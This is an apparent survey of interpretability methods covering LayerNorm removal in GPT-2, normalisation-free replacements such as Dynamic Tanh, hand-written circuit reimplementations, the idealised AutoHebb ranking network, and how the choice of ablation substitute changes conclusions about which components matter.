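Interpretability researchers have long regarded LayerNorm as a nuisance because it makes the effect of each component depend on all the others. They can use variants without LayerNorm to test how much it complicates their analysis.

Direct logit attribution, a common technique, estimates how much a component (such as an attention head) contributes directly to the score of a particular next token. It takes the component's output, divides it by the $\sigma$ recorded in the normal run, and multiplies it by the final matrix. The true direct effect is how much the score changes when one subtracts the component's output just before the final normalisation. The estimate can differ from the true effect because subtracting the output also changes $\sigma$.

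Suppose a head contributes 5 to a token's score before normalisation, everything else contributes 20, and the normalisation scale $\sigma$ is 10 with the head and 8 without it. The score is 25/10 = 2.5 with the head and 20/8 = 2.5 without it, so the head's direct effect is zero, but direct logit attribution gives 5/10 = 0.5. If the scale is fixed at 10, removing the head lowers the score to 20/10 = 2, so the true effect is also 0.5.

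Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences. The average error of the estimate was 49% of the average size of the true effect in the original model, 58% in the control and 0% in the variant. The 0% follows algebraically from the variant's design. The 49% is more useful because it shows how far this common shortcut can mislead someone studying the original model.

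Attribution patching gave a less expected result. In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal state from a run where the model answers correctly into a run where it doesn't, and measures how far this restores the correct answer. This takes a separate run for every state tested. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the results for all the states at once, treating the network as linear around its current state. Neel Nanda, who described the method, had singled out LayerNorm as a particularly awkward obstacle to it.

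The estimates did not improve in the variant, as they should have if LayerNorm were the main source of error. On 480 prompts where the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, the average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer. Studying the original model alone could not settle whether LayerNorm was responsible, because only the variant removes LayerNorm while keeping the other nonlinear parts.

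The third test concerns confidence neurons, a few units in the last MLP that earlier research had identified as regulating the confidence of the model's predictions. Such a neuron writes a large vector into the residual stream, in a direction that the final matrix maps almost to zero. The vector hardly affects any token's score directly, but it raises $\sigma$, so the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else. If two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88%. Doubling $\sigma$ reduces the scores to 2 and 1, which keeps the ranking the same but lowers that probability to 73%.

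If this account is right, the neurons should stop working when the scale is fixed. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in the original Medium model, its control and its variant, and replaced their activations with averages. In the original, replacing all three lowered the entropy of the output (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by over 3%, but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control, so fine-tuning alone had already weakened these neurons. Replacing the activations had no effect in the variant.

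These neurons are still present in the variant, with large weights pointing in much the same directions, but they no longer do anything. Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the variant still uses them to regulate its confidence. A reader commenting on Heimersheim's forum post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* had expected such neurons to disappear after enough training. The finding is less clear in XL, where ablating the top three neurons in the original model moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

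### Is LayerNorm's role really insubstantial?

In the first version of their paper, Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In a revised abstract, they claim only that it is not essential for comparable performance after training. The weaker claim fits the results better, for three reasons.

The first is that the gap stayed about the same throughout fine-tuning, although the researchers expected longer fine-tuning to close it. They take this as a sign that LayerNorm provides a small benefit that more training can't replace. For XL, the gap is also too large to be an accident of the test text. On 1,000 filtered sequences, the variant's loss was 2.568 (95% confidence interval 2.560 to 2.576), against 2.540 (2.532 to 2.548) for the control. These intervals don't include variation between fine-tuning runs.

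The second is overconfidence. In Medium, the average entropy of the output fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53 in the variant. Calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the confidence neurons doesn't seem to explain the whole problem. When the researchers disabled the top three in the control for GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to match the variant's, but the difference in loss was still about 0.06, nearly the entire residual effect for Small on the filtered Pile.

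The third is the average loss of 130 for XL on The Pile. Three of the 10,000 test sequences cause it: a court opinion, a file of Go code and a C++ header file. The median loss per token is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, and the range that covers 99.9% of tokens is also similar. But some tokens in those three sequences have losses of over a million. An average excess of 128 per token over 10.2 million tokens totals about 1.3 billion. The three sequences contain about 3,000 tokens, so each token must contribute about 400,000 on average.

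In all three sequences, the first very bad prediction comes straight after a line break, where the next token is a form feed (an old page-break character), a tab or another line break. The fine-tuning text never contained these combinations. The original XL didn't have this problem, and the formula for LayerNorm shows why its loss could not have grown this large. Before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied, a normalised vector with $d$ entries can't be longer than $\sqrt{d}$. This limits every token's score and therefore the loss on a token, which can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest scores plus the logarithm of the vocabulary size. FakeLN doesn't limit the vector's length, so if an unfamiliar input produces an enormous vector, the scores become enormous too.

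For typical text, it is fair to set three sequences aside and use the median, because an average of 130 would misrepresent a model that works well almost everywhere. But layer normalisation may serve to protect the model against rare, extreme inputs, and the median can't show whether it does. The filtered Pile can't show this either. Baroni and colleagues built it after noticing very high losses on particular tokens, and it excludes every sequence containing a tab, which removes a lot of ordinary source code. It measures how well the variants do on text that resembles their training data.

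### Removing every layer at once, but slowly

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, repeated the removal on all four sizes of GPT-2 with a different method. Their layer mixes LayerNorm with a fixed scaling:

$$\beta+g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,(x-\mu)\odot\tilde\gamma$$

The constant $c$ is set to make the two parts agree as closely as possible at the start, and $\tilde\gamma$ is a second set of learned weights that begins as a copy of $\gamma$. The gate $g$ falls smoothly from 1, which gives ordinary LayerNorm, to 0, which gives a fixed scaling. All the layers share one gate, so they lose their normalisation together. This works, which suggests that the earlier attempts broke GPT-2 because the change was sudden, not because many layers changed at once.

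The next table compares the residual effects of the two methods with every normalisation layer removed. Kanavalau and colleagues used the controls from the earlier study.

| Model | OpenWebText, Baroni | OpenWebText, Kanavalau | The Pile, Baroni | The Pile, Kanavalau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.034 | −0.019 |
| Medium | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| Large | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.127 | 0.031 |
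| XL | 0.025 | 0.051 | 127.75 | 0.183 |

On OpenWebText, the gap for GPT-2 Large has vanished, but the gap for GPT-2 XL has doubled. The Large result weakens the argument that LayerNorm provides a benefit that training can't replace, since a different removal procedure seems to have replaced it. However, differences of a few thousandths could easily come from details of training, especially with borrowed controls. The safest conclusion is that the size of the gap depends on how LayerNorm is removed.

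Removing LayerNorm also doesn't have to produce a model that fails on those three sequences from The Pile, since the new XL variant has a loss of 2.65 on that dataset. That loss is still the new method's worst residual effect, and Kanavalau and colleagues say that robustness to extreme values and unfamiliar text remains an open question.

Their main theoretical result concerns the final normalisation layer, which they argue serves a different purpose from the others. While it is in place, lengthening the last vector does not change the scores, so training does not favour longer vectors. Without it, a longer vector produces larger scores, which reduce the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest score. For example, if the correct token scores 2 and the only other token scores 1, the loss is 0.31. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 reduces it to 0.13, although the model has learned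 nothing new about the text. In small models trained on simple stories, removing the final normalisation layer did make the scores grow rapidly.

To stop this, Kanavalau and colleagues add a penalty that pulls $\sigma$ toward a number chosen before the removal begins. The auxiliary loss in the earlier study only pulls each token's scale toward the current average. If all the vectors grow by the same factor, so does the average, and vectors of equal scale incur no penalty at any size. This may partly explain why the earlier variants were overconfident, although neither study tested it.

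Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalisation layers from another network of GPT-2 Small's size, whose attention and MLP layers use simpler functions than GPT-2's. The aim was to prove facts about parts of the network mathematically, which is easier without a division by $\sigma$. Loss on OpenWebText rose by only 0.0087, but the variant had 5,000 extra steps of training that the source model did not, so this may understate how much removing normalisation raises the loss. Somani warns that the extra steps may also explain why the variant did better than its source on Wikipedia text, and that this was a single run.

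These replications all use GPT-2 or networks no larger than it. Newer language models such as LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek mostly use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean but still divides by a quantity that changes with each token. Kanavalau and colleagues removed RMSNorm from their story models during training, which raised the loss by 0.8% to 1.8%, excluding one failed run. The largest of those models had 30 million parameters, so it is not yet known whether the method works on a modern model with billions.

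### Dynamic Tanh and other replacements

Another line of research replaces normalisation before training starts. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduces Dynamic Tanh, which takes the place of every normalisation layer in a transformer:

$$\text{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The function $\tanh$ leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squashes large ones towards 1 or −1. The learned number $\alpha$ controls where the squashing begins. The idea for Dynamic Tanh came from plotting the inputs of trained LayerNorm layers against their outputs, which often gave an S-shaped curve like $\tanh$. Dynamic Tanh treats each entry of the vector separately and computes no mean or standard deviation, so it isn't a form of normalisation.

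Transformers trained from scratch with Dynamic Tanh in place of LayerNorm can match normalised ones. This is evidence about whether a network needs normalisation to learn, a question that fine-tuning an already trained GPT-2 can't answer. It doesn't show that a network can learn with nothing in LayerNorm's place, because Dynamic Tanh also limits extreme values. With $\alpha = 1$, inputs of 10 and 1,000 both give almost exactly 1 before the final scaling, while FakeLN would make the second output a hundred times the first. Dynamic Tanh before the final matrix therefore limits how high a network's scores can go. The original GPT-2 XL has such a limit, but its variant doesn't.

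Later papers replace tanh with other bounded functions. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a search through many such functions that selected Derf, a similar S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution. Derf did better than LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on tasks involving images, speech and DNA. The gain seemed to come mostly from better performance on new data rather than a closer fit to the training data. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm and proposes a related function that treats outliers more like normalisation does.

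Dynamic Tanh solves only some of the problems for interpretability. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for studying how features in small language models interact, uses it because it acts on each entry separately, which makes it practical to calculate how an MLP's outputs respond to its inputs. But Baroni and colleagues point out that it is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody fully understands. In a model with Dynamic Tanh before its final matrix, direct logit attribution would again be an approximation, because the effect of removing a head would depend on what the other components had added to each entry.

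## Can a hand-simplified circuit replace a learned one?

Hand-set weights can sometimes replace learned ones for a narrowly defined behaviour. The person who sets them can give a reason for every number, whereas nobody knows exactly what most of the parameters in the fine-tuned GPT-2 variants do. One project rewrote the curve detectors in an image classifier by hand. Another reduced a network that learns rankings to a rule simple enough to apply with pencil and paper.

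### Rewriting curve detectors

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014, contains neurons that each respond most strongly to curves facing a particular way. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the network's weights how these neurons detect curves. They then used the main ideas to write a replacement from scratch, which they call an "artificial artificial neural network".

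In InceptionV1, neurons in the first layer respond to edges at particular angles, and later layers combine edges into lines and lines into curves. A neuron that detects an arch, for example, has positive weights from detectors of rising lines on the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right. Each line matches the curve's tangent at that point. Rotating this pattern gives the weights for a curve that faces another way. Because so much of the circuit consists of rotated copies, a few rules can specify about 50,000 weights.

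Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, calls the result a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of neurons over five layers. In software, programmers make a clean-room copy without looking at the original code. Here, a small Python program filled in the weights from a description of the circuit, without using the learned values. The reimplementation could therefore succeed only if the description was good enough, whereas copying the learned values could reproduce the circuit without any understanding of it.

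To test the copy, Cammarata and colleagues showed synthetic curves to both sets of neurons and compared their activations. The hand-written neurons responded approximately as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations. They handled colours and textures less well, because the rules cover only lines and curves.

Similar activations don't tell us how well InceptionV1 would classify images with the hand-written neurons in place of its own. To find out, a researcher would remove the learned curve detectors, connect the hand-written ones to the layers above, and measure accuracy at each stage. If $a$ is the accuracy of the intact network, $a_0$ its accuracy without curve detectors and $a_h$ its accuracy with the hand-written ones, the share of the lost accuracy that returns is

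$$\frac{a_h-a_0}{a-a_0}.$$

Suppose removing the detectors lowers accuracy from 70% to 64%, and replacing them with hand-written neurons raises it to 67%. The hand-written neurons have then recovered half of the lost accuracy.

How much accuracy the hand-written neurons recover depends on what else the researcher allows to change. If they respond in the right places but twice as strongly as the originals, the layers above will receive signals of the wrong size. One multiplier per neuron would correct this without changing any other weight. Retraining all the layers above might recover more accuracy, but it would then be harder to tell how much of the recovery was due to the hand-written neurons.

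*Image Model Interpretability*, an undated list of research problems, includes three questions about curve detectors: how well one can hand-code them, whether one can include colour, and how much performance one can recover. The comparison on synthetic curves partly answers the first question but can't answer the third.

It is also hard to know whether all the curve detectors have been removed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method revealed more curve detectors, which were not apparent from single neurons and filled gaps between the known ones. If a researcher removed only the known neurons, the other features might still pass on information about curves. The fall in accuracy would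 then understate how much the classifier relies on curve detection.

### A network that learns rankings

The second case comes from *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026). AutoHebb networks keep learning while they perform a task. Some of their weights are fixed during the task, while others, called plastic weights, start at zero and can change after every trial. Gradient descent sets the fixed weights beforehand, over as many as 100,000 practice tasks. This is called meta-training because it prepares a network to learn new tasks.

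The plastic weights follow a Hebbian rule, in which a connection changes according to the activity at both of its ends. If $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the activities of the two units, the weight between them changes by

$$\Delta P=\eta\, m\, h_{\text{out}}\,h_{\text{in}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and $m$ is a learning signal shared by all the plastic weights. A small control network computes $m$ from the main network's activity and from feedback on whether the last answer was right. By changing $m$, the control network can speed up learning, reverse its direction or switch it off.

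One of the tasks is transitive inference, such as inferring that Ann is taller than Carl after learning that Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl. For the network, eight items have a hidden order. It receives two items at a time, selects the one it ranks higher and gets feedback on whether the choice was correct. The 20 training trials use only pairs that are adjacent in the order, while the test includes pairs that are further apart. Each item is a list of 100 random values, each +1 or −1, and every task uses new items, so the fixed weights can't store the answers in advance.

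The full-size networks do this well. On non-neighbouring pairs that exclude the two end items, networks with one learning signal were right 90.4% of the time and networks with two were right 98.6% of the time. (The end items are easier because one of them always wins and the other always loses.)

To find out how such networks solve the task, Levine and colleagues used four steps:

1. Find the smallest sufficient architecture. They meta-trained new networks with fewer and fewer parts, for example fewer layers or fewer sets of plastic weights, and kept the simplest that could still do the task.
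2. Observe the network at work. They looked at how the fixed weights differed between the first and second item, and how the learning signal varied with the answer and the feedback.
3. Idealise. Where a component behaved almost like something simpler, they replaced it with the simpler thing, provided that the network still did the task.
4. Analyse the result. They wrote out how each trial changes the idealised network's output and simplified the mathematics until it became an explicit algorithm.

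They treat these steps as approximate and sometimes return to an earlier one. The first step already switches to a different network, since the smallest network is newly trained rather than cut down from a larger one. The findings may therefore not hold for the full-size networks.

### The ranking rule

For transitive inference, the smallest sufficient network has no hidden layer. Its output is a single weighted sum of the 200 numbers that describe the two items. In every meta-trained network, the fixed weights on the second item were roughly the opposite of those on the first. Levine and colleagues therefore set them to exactly +1 for the first item and −1 for the second:

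$$y=(\bar{\mathbf 1}+P)\,x,\qquad \bar{\mathbf 1}=(1,\dots,1,-1,\dots,-1)$$

Before any learning, $P$ is zero and $y$ is the first item's score minus the second's, where an item's score is the sum of its entries. The network chooses according to the sign of $y$. At first the scores are arbitrary, and learning consists of correcting them.

The learning signal depended mainly on whether the answer was right. The idealised signal is 0 after a correct answer and $-\eta$ after an error (with the learning rate now included in the signal), so the rule becomes

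$$P\leftarrow\begin{cases}P & \text{after a correct answer}\\ P-\eta\,y\,x^{\top} & \text{after an error.}\end{cases}$$

After an error, $y$ has the wrong sign, so subtracting a multiple of $y$ pushes the output toward the correct sign. If each item has $d$ entries, a single error on a pair moves each of the two scores by about $d\eta$ times the difference between the scores. Levine and colleagues report that a step size of $d\eta = 0.7$ works for eight items.

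As an example, take three items whose correct order, from lowest to highest, is 1, 2, 3. Suppose their entries happen to add up to 10, −10 and 6. The network sees item 2 first and item 1 second, so $y = -10 - 10 = -20$. The negative sign means that it picks item 1, which is wrong. Each score moves by $0.7 \times 20 = 14$, with item 2 going up and item 1 going down:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
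|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the trial | 10 | −10 | 6 |
| Score after the trial | −4 | 4 | 6 |

The order is now correct. Before the trial, the network would also have ranked item 3 below item 1, because 6 is less than 10. It now ranks them correctly, although no trial has paired them. A trial with items 2 and 3 would change nothing, because the network already ranks that pair correctly.

The example simplifies two details. Item 3's score would actually change a little, because two random lists of 100 entries usually overlap slightly. The network also keeps separate scores for an item shown first and the same item shown second, so this trial changed only item 2's first-position score and item 1's second-position score. Levine and colleagues prove that an item's two scores agree on average over all training sequences.

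The input to a trial has $2d$ entries whose squares are all 1, so after an error the output for the same pair becomes

$$y_{\text{new}}=(1-2d\eta)\,y.$$

With $d\eta = 0.7$, the −20 in the example becomes +8, which agrees with the scores in the table. When $d\eta$ is below 0.5, a single update makes the error smaller but doesn't reverse the choice. When $d\eta$ is 1, the update reverses the sign of $y$ and leaves its size unchanged.

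Levine and colleagues prove their strongest result for this last case. If some set of weights can rank all the items correctly and every training pair keeps coming up, the network will eventually answer all of those pairs correctly. But the proof requires a tiny random change to the fixed weights, so it does not cover weights of exactly +1 and −1, which might make $y$ settle at exactly zero for some pair. In simulations, $y$ rarely settled at zero. Idealising the weights makes the network easier to understand, but it also complicates the proof by removing the small irregularities that would break a tie.

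### Reasoning and retraining

To check an idealisation, Levine and colleagues either reasoned that it was accurate or reran meta-training with it as a hard constraint and looked at the behaviour again. They don't specify which check they used for the ranking network.

The exact values of the fixed weights may make little difference, provided that the second item's weights are the negatives of the first's. The items are random, so their starting scores are arbitrary whatever the fixed weights are, and the plastic weights correct these scores later.

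That condition is only roughly true of the learned weights. Suppose each item has two entries, and the learned weights are 0.9 and 1.2 for the first item and −1.1 and −0.8 for the second. If both items are (1, −1), the output is $0.9 - 1.2 - 1.1 + 0.8 = -0.6$, so the network chooses the second item even though the two are identical. With weights of +1 for the first item and −1 for the second, the output is 0. The idealisation removes a small bias towards one position. Ignoring that bias is reasonable if the aim is to explain ranking, but not if the aim is to explain every choice the network makes.

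This reasoning applies to the network as trained, because no other parameter has changed. But it may miss something, such as two simplifications that cause harm only when combined.

Retraining with a hard constraint instead tests whether a network can learn the task with certain weights fixed at +1 and −1. Gradient descent learns everything else again, including the control network. Even if training succeeds, the new control network may work differently from the old one, and may even compensate for whatever the original varied weights did. A failure would be harder to interpret, as with any retrained variant.

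An intermediate check that takes little compute is to measure the removal effect of putting the simple weights into the trained network. If the effect is close to zero, the idealisation needs no readjustment.

### What the simple learning signal leaves out

Levine and colleagues chose the two-valued learning signal because it was enough to capture basic performance on transitive inference. They caution that the learned control network, or a different idealisation of it, may produce other behavioural patterns of interest.

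One of the study's experiments suggests where to look. After the usual 20 trials, the researchers showed a full-size AutoHebb network the same pair of neighbouring items another 100 times. People and monkeys still know the whole order after this kind of repetition, but two other models in the study fell to chance or close to it on several pairs that included one of the repeated items. The AutoHebb network's answers hardly changed. Its learning signal gradually faded and was fully suppressed after about 20 repetitions.

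The idealised network is also protected from repetition, but in a simpler way. Its signal is zero as soon as it answers the pair correctly, so further repetitions of that pair change nothing. The two networks might therefore look the same after 100 repetitions but differ after five, when the learned signal is still active. To predict how an animal responds to a short run of repeated trials, a researcher would need to know which signal to use.

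The idealised network may also do better than the learned one on long lists. In simulations, it could rank up to about $5d/4$ items, where $d$ is the number of entries in each item, so about 125 items when $d = 100$. A full-size network previously trained on eight items was at chance on some pairs when ranking 20 items after 57 training trials. These figures are comparable only if both networks get the same number of trials. If the idealised network still did better, that would count as a mismatch.

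### Sufficient for which behaviour?

The idealised network shows that subtraction and error correction are sufficient for transitive inference. The evidence is strong because every weight and update can be inspected. The fixed weights are all +1 or −1, so a second mechanism could not go unnoticed, as it could among the millions of adjusted parameters in a fine-tuned variant.

However, a circuit is sufficient only for a particular behaviour. Levine and colleagues also tested list linking, in which the network learns the order of items 1 to 4 and, separately, the order of items 5 to 8. It then sees only the pair 4 and 5, and must infer that everything in the second list ranks above everything in the first. Full-size networks meta-trained only on ordinary transitive inference were 91.8% accurate with one learning signal and 97.6% accurate with two.

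The idealised ranking network can't do it, because each error changes only the items on show. Suppose it has given both lists the scores 10, 20, 30 and 40. When it sees items 5 and 4, the difference is $10 - 40 = -30$, so each score moves by 21:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the linking trial | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| After the linking trial | 10 | 20 | 30 | 19 | 31 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

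Item 5 now ranks above item 4, as it should. But item 4 has dropped below items 2 and 3, and item 5 has risen above items 6 and 7, so the trial has put both lists out of order without joining them. Showing the linking pair again won't help, because the network now answers it correctly and makes no further changes.

A successful network has to move items it can't see. The simplest one that Levine and colleagues found has a hidden layer and two sets of plastic weights:

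$$y=(\mathbf 1+\alpha_2P_2)(W+\alpha_1P_1)\,x$$

$\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are positive constants, and $W$ is a random matrix whose weights for the second item are the negatives of those for the first, so the subtraction now happens in the hidden layer. $P_1$ stores which items have appeared together, and $P_2$ stores the outcomes of past trials. When item 5 appears, $P_1$ also brings back traces of the items that accompanied it earlier, such as item 6, so raising the score of item 5 raises their scores too. Levine and colleagues prove that a single linking trial puts all the items from two lists in the correct order if the network has learned both lists perfectly, the items are nearly uncorrelated, and the learning rates are in a suitable range.

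The ranking network therefore explains well how a network can do transitive inference, but not everything else the full-size networks can do. It fails at linking because the search for the smallest architecture had already removed the second set of plastic weights, which ordinary transitive inference doesn't require. Rounding the weights to +1 and −1 didn't cause the failure. If the stated behaviour had included linking, the search would have stopped at a larger network.

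### Sufficient does not mean necessary

A hand-set replacement gives little evidence that the behaviour requires the replacement's mechanism. Levine and colleagues point out that a fixed random layer placed before the output could remove the separate scores for first and second position. Two hand-set networks with different internal parts would then perform the same task, so neither design would be necessary.

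Other results in the study suggest that transitive inference doesn't require a learning signal either. A comparison network with plastic weights but no learning signal was right on 87.8% of the test pairs, against 90.4% for AutoHebb with one signal. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the margins (two standard errors over six networks) are 2.2 and 5.3 points respectively. Levine and colleagues conclude that meta-training, Hebbian plasticity and the learning signal are jointly essential to AutoHebb's consistently strong results, but this conclusion is about their whole set of tasks and rests partly on comparisons between models that differ in several ways at once.

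Claims that a component is necessary also depend on how thoroughly people have searched for alternatives. Levine and colleagues could not get a network to link lists with fewer than two sets of plastic weights, but they acknowledge that they have not proved that a deeper network with one set and a richer control network cannot do it.

Researchers have to interfere with the original network to find out whether it relies on a mechanism. Olah gives an example from another InceptionV1 circuit, where removing a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. A hand-written copy can't supply this evidence, however accurate it is, because a researcher can build and run it without touching the original network.

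## Why can ablation and readjusted variants give different answers?

Ablation acts directly on the original network, but its result also depends on how the rest of the network responds. Later layers may receive signals unlike any in training, which makes the missing component look more important than it is. Other parts may compensate for the missing component, which makes it look less important than it is. Readjustment can correct the problems caused by unfamiliar signals, but the extra training may build a replacement that the original network never had.

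### Four ways to ablate a component

Later layers still need an input when a component is missing, so every ablation puts something in its place. There are four common substitutes:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, chosen at random.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the network's outputs closest, on average, to the original ones.

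Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. They define the constant as

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's normal output on input $x$, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between them. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

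Two imaginary components show how much the substitute matters. One outputs 99, 100 or 101 with equal probability, and the next layer uses this value directly. The other outputs −1 or 1 with equal probability, but the next layer uses only its square. The table gives the mean squared error in the value that the next layer works with:

| Substitute | Component with values near 100 | Component with values −1 and 1 |
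|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10,000.67 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 1 |
| Resample | 1.33 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0.67 | 0 |

Zero ablation exaggerates the importance of the component whose values are near 100, just as it did for the attention head that adds 100. The component with values −1 and 1 carries no information for the next layer, because its square is always 1. But its average is 0, so zero and mean ablation both do damage by setting it to a value it never produces. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about real neurons, that mean ablation, like zero ablation, can push a network into states it doesn't normally enter.

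Li and Janson separate two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information about the input, and spoofing introduces false information. Spoofing may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The four substitutes all delete the component's information about the current input completely, so they differ only in how much they spoof.

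Optimal ablation does the least damage of any substitute that ignores the input. The error from a random substitute is an average of the errors from fixed values, so it can't be lower than the error from the best fixed value, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even under optimal ablation if the component has no neutral value.

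They measured the difference in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On their account, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing.

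Another option is counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on a matched prompt, here the same sentence with different names. This causes less confusion because it keeps most of the context intact, but suitable pairs of prompts are hard to construct for many behaviours, and the substitute still carries some information about the original sentence. Optimal ablation ranked components in much the same order as counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

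Optimal ablation is a small readjustment, because holding a head at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and changing one bias. The error that remains is therefore a residual effect. Ablation and readjustment differ in how much of the rest of the network is allowed to change.

### When the substitute changes the conclusion

We can write a component's output as $\mu+\delta(x)$, an average plus a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The two ablations should therefore give similar results when $\mu$ is close to zero.

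*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this. The study ablated the units most closely associated with various grammatical rules, once by setting their activations to zero and once by setting them to their averages, and correlated the two sets of accuracy drops. The correlations were between 0.988 and 0.999 in models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, whose average activations are close to zero. They were 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

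Sometimes the choice of substitute reverses the finding. A forum post, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, describes a search for the attention head behind one feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The feature responds when a word or phrase appears for the second time. Setting one head's output to zero reduced the feature's activity by 57%, and the author had half-drafted a write-up naming that head as the cause. Replacing the same head's output with its average raised the activity by 7%, and no other head in that layer had a large effect either. This is an informal result from one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not hold up.

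The highest-ranked component can also stay the same when the type of ablation changes. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small ranked highest for recalling facts under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping activations between prompts, and only the size of the effects changed. The type of ablation matters more when comparing methods that estimate importance from gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that some methods predict the results of interchange interventions well but do much less well at predicting the results of zero ablation.

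### Removing more than the component

A better substitute doesn't help if the ablation also removes something other than the component under study. This happened in the genetic-sequence networks that Tian studied, where removing blocks also removed the normalisation layers inside them.

These layers normalise the value $x_t$ at position $t$ with a mean and standard deviation taken over a set of positions $S$:

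$$z_t=\gamma\,\frac{x_t-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}+\beta$$

If $S$ covers the whole sequence, changing the input at one position slightly changes the output at every other position. For two different positions $s$ and $t$, the effect is

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_s}=-\frac{\gamma}{\sigma_S}\cdot\frac{1+\hat{x}_t\hat{x}_s}{|S|}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the normalised value before $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $|S|$ is the number of values in the set. In Tian's main networks, each such effect is only about 0.00003 times as large as the effect of a position on itself, so a researcher who changed one position at a time would probably ignore it. But there are thousands of these effects and together they exactly cancel the direct effect. The reason is that adding the same number to every $x$ also raises $\mu_S$ by that number, which leaves $z_t$ unchanged.

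This path gives every position a summary of the whole sequence. The summary is very useful when labels come in long runs, because if a stretch of chromosome comes almost entirely from one ancestral population, the overall proportion is nearly enough to label every position. In an artificial version of the task with few label changes, a network whose ordinary connections reached only 9 positions was 96.7% accurate. Perfect use of all 4,096 positions would give 97.6%, while 9 positions alone would give about 55%.

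Tian's full network has nine blocks, which together extend its reach from 9 to 2,049 positions. The experiment removes every block after the first, either from a trained network or before training begins. Changing only the type of normalisation isolates the effect of the path. The next table gives the accuracy lost, as a fraction, at one level of difficulty on simulated chromosomes:

| Normalisation | Path along the sequence? | Lost by ablation | Lost by training without the blocks | Ratio |
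|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | No | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
| Batch normalisation | Only during training | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
| Instance normalisation | Yes | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| Group normalisation | Yes | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

The loss from ablation is much the same in every row, so ablation alone can't distinguish the networks that need a long reach from those that don't. Training without the blocks separates them clearly. The shorter network does badly if it has no path, because it has no other source of distant context. If it does have a path, the normalisation layers in its one remaining block provide nearly all the context it needs. The ablated network still has those layers, but its weights suit the old arrangement and can't use them.

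On real chromosomes from the 1000 Genomes Project, ablating the blocks worsened performance by 0.2919, while training without them worsened it by 0.0181, a ratio of 16.1. That ratio is imprecise because its denominator is small and varied by 0.0105 across only three seeds, so it is fair to summarise the difference as an order of magnitude. The path also matters only for some tasks. With about ten label changes per sequence, a long reach helped nearly as much with the path as without it.

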